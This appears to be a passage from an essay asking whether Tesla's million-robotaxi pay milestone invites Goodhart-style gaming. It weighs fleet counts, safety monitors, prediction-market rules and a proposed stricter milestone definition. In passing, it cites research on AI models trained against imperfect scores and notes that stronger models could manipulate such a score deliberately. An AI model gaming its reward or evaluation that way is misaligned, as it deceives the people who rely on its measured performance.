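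When a company announces a million robotaxis, a careful reader asks whether it has counted too generously. Safety thresholds raise the opposite concern, because a company that reports its models remain below a danger threshold may have been too strict about what counts as crossing it.

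## Whether this is a case of Goodhart's law

People who distrust a company's milestones often cite Goodhart's law, though it fits only part of the robotaxi story. The law applies if the number of cars without a driver was a trustworthy measure until pressure distorted it, but not if the company defined the number loosely from the start.

### The four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They call whoever relies on the proxy the "regulator", which in the case of Musk's pay means Tesla's directors and shareholders.

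In regressional Goodhart, people who select for an imperfect proxy also select for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is seldom the best. California's disengagement table for 2019 ranked Baidu ahead of Waymo on the basis of six disengagements, so anyone who picked the leader from it was selecting partly for luck. This variant has little relevance to a milestone for one company, because nobody is choosing among several companies.

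In extremal Goodhart, the proxy moves beyond the range in which people observed its link with the goal. The number of times test drivers take over is an example. When software makes a mistake every few miles, drivers stay alert, and fewer takeovers mean better software. Once it makes one only every few thousand miles, drivers' attention drifts, and the count may also fall because they miss mistakes. The number of driverless cars fits this variant poorly, because it probably becomes a better guide to the software's quality as the fleet grows very large.

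Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the proxy directly and breaks the relationship that made it informative. A company with good software tends to run many cars because each one earns money, so a large fleet suggests good software. If managers make fleet size a target and order more cars, the fleet grows but the software at first stays the same. The extra cars also collect more driving data, which may improve the software later.

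Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Moving a robotaxi's safety monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat looks similar, since it empties the seat that people check while the employee still watches the road. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained on an imperfect score, reports that its experiments were unlikely to capture this variant because the models were too weak to manipulate the score on purpose, as companies can.

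The dates don't fit an adversarial reading of Musk's award, however. Tesla put its monitors in the passenger seat in June 2025, three months before the directors granted the shares, so the pay milestone cannot have caused that decision. Musk's earlier promises and the share price may have given Tesla a reason to leave the driver's seat empty, and the company also had an engineering reason to test its cars with nobody at the wheel.

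### When a company buys software and when it hires people

A simple cost model shows when a company would let the proxy diverge from the goal. Suppose customers require a fixed level of reliability, R, from a taxi service. The software supplies part of it, c (for capability), and people supply the rest, h (for human support), by monitoring cars, answering their requests or rescuing them, so c + h = R. The target is based only on N, the number of cars with no driver aboard, and not on how R is split between c and h.

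A company pays for better software once and copies it to every car, but it pays for human support car by car. Suppose engineers can add a point of reliability for K a year, and support staff can add it for w a year per car. For a fleet of N cars, engineers are cheaper only if N is greater than K/w. Below that size, a company that minimises its costs hires support staff, and N can rise while c stays flat.

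In an invented example, the service needs 100 points and the software supplies 90. Covering each missing point with staff costs $1,000 per car per year. Having engineers add the first point to the software costs $50 million a year, and each further point costs twice as much as the one before.

| Cars | Software's points (c) | Engineering cost per year | Staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | $0 | $10 million |
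| 150,000 | 92 | $150 million | $1.2 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 95 | $1.55 billion | $5 billion |

Fleet size doesn't indicate how capable the software is for fleets of up to 50,000 cars, because a company with a dozen cars and a company with 40,000 would both have 90 points. Above 50,000, fleet size is loosely related to capability. A fleet of a million cars would still need a great deal of human support, because the sixth extra point would cost $1.6 billion to gain through engineering and only $1 billion through staffing.

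The number of cars therefore tracks capability when human support is too expensive to scale, so a target of a million cars is much harder to meet in name only than a pilot. Tesla could staff its first dozen cars in Austin with a dozen monitors at trivial cost. With a million cars on the road and one supervisor for every ten, it would need 100,000 people on duty at once.

Cheap labour weakens this protection. If remote workers in a low-wage country cut the cost of support to a tenth, the company in the example would have no reason to improve its software until it had 500,000 cars. A large reward also weakens it. Musk's agreement requires a million Robotaxis for only three months, and the company in the example could support that many cars on its original software for that long for $2.5 billion. Shareholders would bear that cost, while Musk could gain more than $8 billion from the first tranche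 alone if Tesla's market value also reached its target.

The model also treats software and people as interchangeable, which is only partly true. Remote staff see the road with a delay, so they can make up only for slower failures, such as a car stuck behind a lorry. So even in a small fleet, a car with nobody aboard is better evidence than one with only the driver's seat empty.

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, made a similar argument about costs in an interview quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, saying that even Waymo had very few cars because they were not economical. He also called the empty seats "a little bit deceiving" because of the elaborate remote centres behind them, though he said he did not know their full extent. Waymo later reported about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, so remote labour is unlikely to be the main cause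 of its costs. The cars, their upkeep and years of development, which Karpathy also mentioned, are more plausible causes.

### Rewarding one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argue that when an employer can measure only part of a job, incentive pay makes people work harder but also directs their attention towards the measured part. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more goods but of lower quality.

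Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract may contain no bonus. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The builder can divide effort freely between speed and care, so any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to put all effort into speed. On a fixed fee, the builder will still do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the owner asks.

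A robotaxi company's directors can count cars with no driver aboard much more easily than they can judge how little human help the software needs. The builder example suggests that they should reward the count weakly or not at all, and Tesla's award does the opposite. But a bonus does less harm when effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured task easier. In a small fleet, launching cars and improving the software compete for the same money and engineers. In a very large fleet, better software makes each extra car cheaper to run, so a company that wants more cars also has a reason to improve the software.

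Ownership also offers some protection. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that strong bonuses suit independent contractors better than employees, because contractors own the assets they work with and lose money if they neglect them. Musk already held a large block of Tesla shares before the award, so neglecting the software would cost him money too. This protection works only as far as the share price reflects the quality of the software, which investors cannot easily observe.

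### Selecting on a measure with errors in it

Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the measure M equals the true goal G plus noise. If someone keeps only the cases in which M is above a threshold and then raises the threshold, the effect on G depends on how common very large noise values are.

If errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that a very high M nearly always comes with a high G. Suppose G is also normally distributed and independent of the errors, and both average zero. The expected G when M passes a threshold is then roughly the threshold multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)), according to a formula derived in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). If the errors have a quarter of G's variance, the expected G is about 80% of the threshold, however high the threshold is. M therefore overstates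 G, but selecting on M still raises G.

Selection can fail when the noise has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extremely good cases. An enormous M is then most likely the result of one enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the noise is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, stronger selection eventually returns the expected goal to its average before any selection, which is no better than choosing at random.

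Results can get worse before they return to that average. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a goal whose value lies between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a power law. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the goal first improves and then falls. Among the cases that pass, those with higher scores can be worse. They suggest that even if M and G have an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting less than about the top 14% could be counterproductive. If the size of the errors depends on the goal, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit.

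Miles per disengagement had this damaging kind of error. Apple's choice of which takeovers to count changed its 2018 figure about 2,000-fold, so a company may top a ranking simply because its definition leaves out the most takeovers.

A yes-or-no milestone resembles this selection in one respect, because an observer who hears that a company has met it learns only that M passed a threshold. The size of the possible error matters more than the threshold. In a fleet of a dozen cars, people can make up for almost any shortfall in the software, so passing is weak evidence of autonomy. In a fleet of a million, paying enough people to do this would cost so much that a very large shortfall is unlikely.

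The theorems are much less useful for judging whether a particular company has cheated. They describe many cases and a threshold that keeps rising, while Musk's agreement has one company and one fixed number. Most of them also assume that errors are independent of the goal, but a robotaxi company chooses its own error, and the company with the weakest software has the most reason to hire people to supervise its cars. A formula also cannot decide whether a monitor in the passenger seat is a "human driver". That definition matters more for a milestone than for a continuous measure, because a slightly generous one raises a crash-free mileage figure slightly but can turn a missed milestone into a met one.

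### Loose wording or a measure that stopped working

A sceptic could say that Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain this case. Goodhart wrote about regularities already observed, such as the link between money and inflation. Nobody has observed a fleet of a million robotaxis, so there is no established link between fleet size and software quality to break. On this view, Tesla picked a flattering name and its lawyers wrote a loose clause, as companies often do.

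The objection is right about much of what happened, but it does not cover the empty driver's seat, which used to be a fairly good proxy. When Waymo and Cruise carried the public with nobody at the wheel, there was normally no employee elsewhere in the car either. After Tesla's launch in Austin, an observer also had to check the passenger seat and, for some rides, the car behind. Goodhart's law describes this change well, because the empty seat became less informative once a company had something to gain from emptying it while employees still supervised the ride.

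Presto's "non-intervention" rate for its drive-through orders is a different case, because the company being measured chose a definition that left out most of the people doing the work. The rate never measured how much the software did, so it had no link with automation that could break. Musk's pay agreement has part of the same problem, since Tesla's side wrote a condition that covers only people inside the vehicle, though Tesla, unlike Presto, published the wording. A conflict of interest explains both cases better than Goodhart's law does, and a careful reader could find the weakness on the first day.

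A company can also change a definition after people have started to rely on it. Tesla's switch from "unsupervised" to "autonomous" miles in December 2026 may be an example. Each measure could be sound, but part of the growth from one to the other might come from the change in wording. Musk's agreement fixes its wording in advance, but the directors can interpret it, which leaves room for a similar change when they decide whether he has earned the shares.

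Under Goodhart's law, the count and the goal should drift apart as the reward for the count grows. At Tesla, they have moved closer together. After the directors tied billions of dollars to a count of cars without drivers in September 2025, Tesla began taking monitors out of its cars. One company over fifteen months is little evidence against a general tendency, and Tesla's fleet of about 1,300 cars is too far from the million-car milestone for the award to create much pressure yet. But nothing so far suggests that the award has corrupted the count.

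### Supervised taxis as a step towards driverless ones

Another defence of early milestones is that a supervised service is a step towards full autonomy. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of AI foundations, disputed part of this in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* on 26 August 2026. He called improving a Level 2 system until it reaches full autonomy a "false summit", a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top. He argued that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because human supervisors may compensate for its problems without noticing. For example, a driver who slows down early for a confusing junction prevents the system's mistake and keeps it out of the data.

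Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* read the passage as aimed at Tesla, though Thirumalai did not name the company. He told Axios that Waymo wanted to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has years of testing.

The timing was awkward for Waymo. Six days earlier, Bonk had reported signs that Tesla's Austin fleet was running without monitors, and by December Tesla was carrying passengers in eight cities with no employee aboard. Tesla had spent years developing driver assistance, so if "false summit" means that this route cannot lead to driverless cars, Tesla has disproved it, at least within a limited operating domain.

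Thirumalai's narrower claim still holds: supervised miles cannot replace driverless ones. Tesla's taxis first carried passengers in public traffic with no employee aboard in January 2026, and Tesla took about seven more months to remove the monitors from the rest of the Austin fleet. Thirumalai also wrote that Level 4 can be achieved *safely* only with a purpose-built system. Tesla's injury record so far is encouraging, but its cars have driven less than a twentieth of Waymo's driverless distance, too little to settle the question for the most serious crashes.

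Waymo also used supervision as a step, charging for rides in California with a safety driver in the car before it could charge for rides without one. The companies differ over how much supervised driving proves, and Waymo has the better argument. In the cost model, a supervised mile shows only that c and h together reached R, whereas a mile with no staff in the car or following it shows that the software supplied at least the part that remote staff cannot.

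The number of cars still matters. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, reported on 22 September that only eight cars had been active in Austin over the previous seven days, after a surge around the Cybercab's launch. That count is hard to reconcile with Tesla's mileage. Its driverless cars covered nearly a million miles in the 27 days from 3 to 30 September, roughly 35,000 a day, so eight cars would each have had to drive more than 4,000 miles a day. Either most of the driving took place in other cities or the count missed many cars. If Lambert's figure was right, the removal of monitors was weak evidence of how large a service Tesla could sustain in Austin that week.

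Supervised services do not always become automatic ones. Cruise carried passengers with nobody at the wheel, but its cars still needed frequent remote help, and General Motors later stopped funding it. In June 2025, riders in Austin could not have told from the empty driver's seat whether Tesla's service would become automatic, as Waymo's did, or fall short, as Cruise's did.

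## Writing a milestone definition that requires the capability

People who bet on self-driving cars have to decide in advance what would settle the bet, because they can lose money or reputation if the wording is loose. Several have published their rules and then had to apply them to real taxi services. The disputes that followed revealed most of the conditions a good milestone definition needs.

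### Rodney Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars and promised to score them every year until 2050. For each kind of taxi service, he gave the earliest year it could appear.

| Service | No earlier than |
|---|---|
| A "driverless 'taxi' service in a major US city", with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 |
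| Such services in "10 major US cities", in cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 |
| Such a service in "50 of the 100 biggest US cities" | 2028 |
| A driverless taxi in one major city "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations" | 2032 |

The milestone's wording does not define "driverless". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks explains that in 2018 people took self-driving to mean that a car needed no human control after being given a destination. He therefore did not count Cruise's 2023 San Francisco taxis, because staff intervened a few percent of the time. Waymo's service there looked like the one he had predicted for 2032, but he did not count it either, for the same reason. He also created a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that seems to have arrived but relies on people whom the companies do not disclose.

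In summer 2026, Brooks changed the rule for his 50-city prediction. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) counts taxis with remote staff but not services with a safety driver in either front seat. He then declared the prediction correct 18 months early, since Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong. The new rule is easy to trust because it works against him by letting more services count. But he did not apply it to his 2032 prediction. If he had, Waymo would have beaten his date by about eight years.

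In a forum discussion of the scorecard, calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. That figure counts test drivers taking the wheel, not remote advice, so it does not refute Brooks's point. The complaint is still partly fair, because "driverless" now means different things in the 2028 and 2032 predictions.

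### A bet on Level 5 by 2030

The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have bet $10,000, payable to the winner's chosen charity, on whether Level 5 cars will be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by the start of 2030. Carmack bet that they will be. Atwood writes in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* that the car must do all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters or emergencies, and that the journey must require "zero human attention or interaction". Any of the ten most populous US cities counts as a major city.

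The bet's terms are much tighter than Tesla's, but they leave three questions open. SAE lets the maker assign the level, so a company could declare its own car Level 5. SAE also allows remote assistants at Level 5, while "zero human attention" seems to exclude them, unless it refers only to the passenger. The bet names no judge, so the two men will have to agree on the result. They probably will, since they are friends betting for charity, but that arrangement is unsuitable when billions of dollars are at stake.

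The bet's outcome would also reveal little about partial success. If Waymo served every large American city by 2030 but stopped in heavy snow, Atwood would win, just as he would if no company had built a self-driving taxi.

### Polymarket's question about a driverless launch

The prediction site Polymarket took real-money bets on whether Tesla would launch "a fully driverless taxi service" by 30 June 2025. Electrek's *Elon Musk said to bet on Tesla delivering Robotaxi in June* gives the rules. Members of the public had to be able to summon and ride in a Tesla that no human, "onboard or remote", was actively controlling. A person could be in the car or watch from a distance in case of emergency, but must not be "physically positioned to take control". Invite-only services did not qualify. "A consensus of credible reporting" would decide the outcome.

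Musk called the bet a "money-making opportunity" when the market gave Tesla a 14% chance. Trading then rose from under $500,000 to over $7 million. Tesla launched on 22 June, but by the last day of the month the chance had fallen to about 1% or 2%. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week*, attributed this to one unmet condition, that the service be open to riders without an invitation. Electrek thought the safety monitor's stop switch also disqualified it. The rules can be read either way on this point, because the monitor was there only for emergencies but could also stop the car.

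Polymarket reused the rules with later deadlines. Struct, a site that records the trades, shows $12 million traded on the version that ended in October 2025. For the version with a June 2026 deadline, Struct lists the last trades, from around September 2025, at 99.9 cents on the dollar for "Yes". Tesla still had a monitor in every Austin car at the time and gave its first ride without one four months later. The most likely explanation for the price is that Tesla had opened the service beyond invited riders. If so, traders were almost certain that a taxi with an employee in the front seat counted as "fully driverless" under the rules.

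### Fourteen rules on Manifold

A question on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, defined "driverless" in much more detail. *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) begins with "Will we conclude" because its author, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, expected to need hindsight. An earlier version, *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?*, had ten rules in July 2025, and the list later grew to fourteen.

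The added rules and later clarifications deal mostly with people who supervise the car. Remote driving meant "No". So did a monitor in the passenger seat who had to watch the road with a finger on an emergency brake, even if the brake was never needed. The author's example was that a car that would run over a child who stepped into the road needs its monitor even in a summer when no child does so. In January 2026 the author added a useful distinction between a button that brakes at once to prevent a crash, which is supervision, and one that makes the car stop as soon as it safely can, which leaves the car in control.

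The question was hard to settle even with fourteen rules, because the facts were not public. Nobody outside Tesla knew what the monitors' button did or how closely remote staff watched. The author gave Tesla until 22 June 2026 to be open about remote driving and disengagements, after which the answer would presumably be "No". The answer would also have been "No" if monitors were still aboard on that date. That day, Tesla North's *Tesla's Robotaxi Turns 1. Here's How Far It's Actually Come* (2026) reported that Tesla had removed its front-seat monitors entirely. Bonk saw the first signs of this in Austin about two months later. A judge who relied on press reports could have accepted either account.

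The author also had a stake in the answer. In AGI Friday's *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis*, he had forecast that Tesla would not launch at Level 4 that summer, and he warned traders about this conflict of interest. In May 2026, after Tesla released its 17 crash narratives, AGI Friday's *Teslapologetics* (2026) counted five or six crashes that were Tesla's fault in about two million miles. The narratives and Tesla's letter to Senator Markey about remote staff did more to move him in Tesla's favour than a year of argument over the rules, and convinced him that the software was somewhere between Level 3 and Level 4.

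### Eight conditions

Three of the conditions concern human help. The definition has to rule out anyone, in the car or following it, whose task is to watch the road or stop the car. It also has to limit remote driving and require the company to disclose how many staff support each car. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether these services make money, and he lists helpers whom a count of remote agents would miss. For example, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 a job, through an app called Honk, for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

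The definition should require a company to state its operating domain for each period, because the domain can shrink after the announcement. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks. The definition also needs a minimum number of rides per vehicle. The creator of the Manifold market would have accepted a launch that served ten members of the public, and Musk's pay agreement might count a car that never has a customer.

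The service also needs a crash rate based on enough miles to be statistically meaningful, and it has to keep operating. Under Tesla's agreement, a goal counts as permanently achieved once the company has met it for three months.

The last condition is that the judge does not gain from the answer. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate a commercial ride-hailing* (2025) relied on information "as reported by Tesla", so Tesla supplied the result of a forecast about itself. Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required a service that "is considered at least SAE 4" but did not specify whose judgment counted. It closed as "No" in July 2025.

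### Tesla's milestone rewritten

The original definition in Tesla's agreement requires a daily average of a million Robotaxis "without a human driver in the vehicle" over three months. A version that applies the eight conditions could read as follows.

Tesla reaches the milestone when, in each of four consecutive quarters, it or others on its behalf operate a daily average of at least one million vehicles in a passenger service, and:

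1. Nobody in a vehicle, or in another vehicle accompanying it, has the task of watching the road or stopping the car. Riders may ask the car to pull over.
2. Nobody elsewhere watches a journey in order to intervene immediately. Remote staff may drive a car only from a standstill, at up to 10 mph, and less than once per 10,000 fleet miles.
3. For each remote or roadside worker on duty, including contractors, at least 50 cars are carrying or collecting passengers. Tesla publishes the figure every quarter.
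4. Before each quarter, Tesla publishes the area, roads, hours and weather in which the service will run. Customers can book a ride between any two addresses in that area, with stops within 200 metres of each.
5. The vehicles average at least ten paid rides a day each.
6. Over at least 50 million miles, the fleet has fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury per mile than human drivers on the same roads, with 95% confidence.
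7. If the average falls below one million before Musk owns the shares outright, the milestone lapses.
8. An outside auditor with access to Tesla's records decides. Shareholders other than Musk choose the auditor, who may not own Tesla shares.

The numbers are judgements, and other people could defend different ones. At the limit in condition 2, a car that drives 177 miles a day, the rough December average for Tesla's listed fleet, would need a remote driver about once every eight weeks. With fifty cars per worker, wages would cost about 3 cents a mile at $30 an hour and 20 mph, and a million cars on the road at once would need 20,000 workers. The 50 million miles in condition 6 are close to the distance covered in Waymo's 2025 journal results. A small company would need years to drive that far, but a million cars would do it in about seven hours at the same daily mileage.

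The literal wording of the old definition and the new one give different answers in several of the earlier test cases.

| Arrangement | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| An employee sits in the driver's seat while FSD drives | No | No |
| A safety monitor sits in the front passenger seat | Open | No |
| An employee watches from a car that follows | Yes | No |
| One employee in an office supervises ten cars by video | Yes | No |
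| Staff drive the car remotely from pick-up to drop-off | Open | No |
| A customer's own car works on Tesla's network with nobody at the wheel | Yes | Yes, if it carries enough riders |
| A Level 4 car serves a few districts | Yes | Yes, if Tesla publishes the limits |

The new version excludes arrangements in which a person has to monitor the driving because the software can't. It still allows remote staff and small service areas, because a Level 4 taxi can have both.

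### Tesla, Waymo and Motional under the new definition

No company has a million robotaxis, so the table shows whether each company's existing fleet meets each condition. Tesla's column covers only its cars in Texas and Florida, since its Bay Area cars have drivers. "Not disclosed" means that public figures don't show whether the fleet meets the condition.

| Condition | Tesla | Waymo | Motional |
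|---|---|---|---|
| A million vehicles | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Nobody aboard or following to supervise | Met | Met | Met |
| Remote driving within the limits | Not disclosed | Met | Not disclosed |
| At least 50 active cars per worker | Not disclosed | Not met | Not disclosed |
| Published domain, with rides throughout it | Not met | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Ten paid rides per car per day | Not disclosed | Met | Not disclosed |
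| Fewer serious crashes over 50 million miles | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Four quarters of driverless service | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Outside auditor checks every condition | Not met | Not met | Not disclosed |

Waymo had about 17 moving cars per remote agent on a rough estimate from its February 2026 figures, so it fails the staffing condition on that estimate but would pass if the limit were 15. It easily passes the rides condition. Webull reported more than 500,000 rides a week in 2026, and Waymo would need over 7,000 cars to average fewer than ten rides per car per day. Its operating domain is harder to judge, because Waymo opposed a duty to publish changes to it, and in January Brooks could not tell whether the cars would run in snow. The audit of Waymo's remote centre covered only remote assistance, so Waymo also fails the last condition.

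Tesla fails the domain requirement because riders could not book everywhere inside the enlarged Austin boundary. Its safety record may be good, but 10 million miles are too few to tell. Most of the entries in Motional's column reflect how new its service is, since it removed its safety drivers only this month.

Nine of the 27 cells are undisclosed, and Tesla could easily fill its three. It bills every ride, schedules every remote worker and has to authorise each remote drive, so it must already have the numbers. At early December's pace, the limit in condition 2 would allow Tesla's fleet about 23 remote drives a day, and Tesla knows whether it has more. It would probably also meet the condition on rides. Even if each ride took 15 miles of driving, including the trip to collect the customer, 177 miles a day would allow nearly 12. But the two figures that would show how much human help the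 fleet needs are missing, so nobody outside Tesla can say whether its cars would meet the definition at any scale. A contract can treat an undisclosed figure as a failure, which gives the company a reason to publish.

### What a strict definition costs

Companies can exploit loopholes in a new definition too. If the definition limits remote driving, staff can move a car with a series of "nudges" and call them advice. A company could offer cheap short trips to raise its rides per car, or leave difficult junctions out of its operating domain to improve its crash rate. Some responses would be dangerous. A company close to its remote-driving limit might leave a stranded car across a junction, and one with a deadline might remove safety monitors before its software was ready. The crash condition would discourage such choices only after somebody had been hurt.

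Disclosure also has a drawback, but the rewritten milestone requires Tesla to publish only its operating domain and one staffing average, not the detailed logs that Waymo protects as trade secrets.

Definitions also go out of date. Brooks's ten-city prediction describes taxis that people also drive at other times, because in 2018 he expected owners' cars to do both jobs. Waymo built a dedicated fleet instead, so on a literal reading it could serve every American city without meeting the description. Tesla could likewise miss the rewritten milestone for a reason unrelated to automation, because there may not be enough customers. Ten paid rides a day for a million cars is ten million rides, about 140 times Waymo's volume.

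A strict rule can also hide important progress. Hetzner thought that missing the Polymarket deadline did not diminish what Tesla had achieved that week. Under the rewritten milestone, removing the monitors in Austin would have earned Musk nothing.

### Combined measures, audits and graded milestones

Using several measures together makes cheating harder if improving one dishonestly makes another worse. A company that answers fewer requests for help will have more stuck cars, so a limit on remote drives should come with a count of long stops. California's DMV took a step toward this with its proposed replacement for disengagement counts, but it is too early to know whether the new reports will be harder to game. Adding measures also does little good when the company keeps the data to itself, as happened with the fourteen rules on Manifold.

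The case for audits has better evidence behind it. The companies that refused to give Senator Markey their intervention rates could let an auditor check the logs and publish only whether each company met the limits, which would protect most trade secrets. TÜV SÜD's inspection of Waymo's remote centre is a small precedent. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic are a larger one, and led to findings that METR could hardly have reached from public documents. But Anthropic could redact the evidence, so an auditor needs a contractual right to publish its verdict, and the company should not be able to dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome verdict.

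Graded milestones reduce the reward for winning an argument over a definition. Suppose a board has to decide whether to count 50,000 doubtful cars that would take the fleet from 950,000 to a million. Under Tesla's agreement, the decision could be worth the whole first tranche, which would be $8.2 billion if Tesla's market value had just reached $2 trillion. If the same reward rose in proportion to the fleet, the decision would be worth about $410 million. The Manifold author similarly said he might settle the market at a probability instead of "Yes" or "No" if the truth proved impossible to establish.

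Grading also recognises useful early steps, as California's staged permits do. The state can withdraw those permits, as it did with Cruise, and payments for those steps would need to be revocable too. They would also need the tightest limits on human help, because a company with only a few hundred cars can afford to assign a person to each one.
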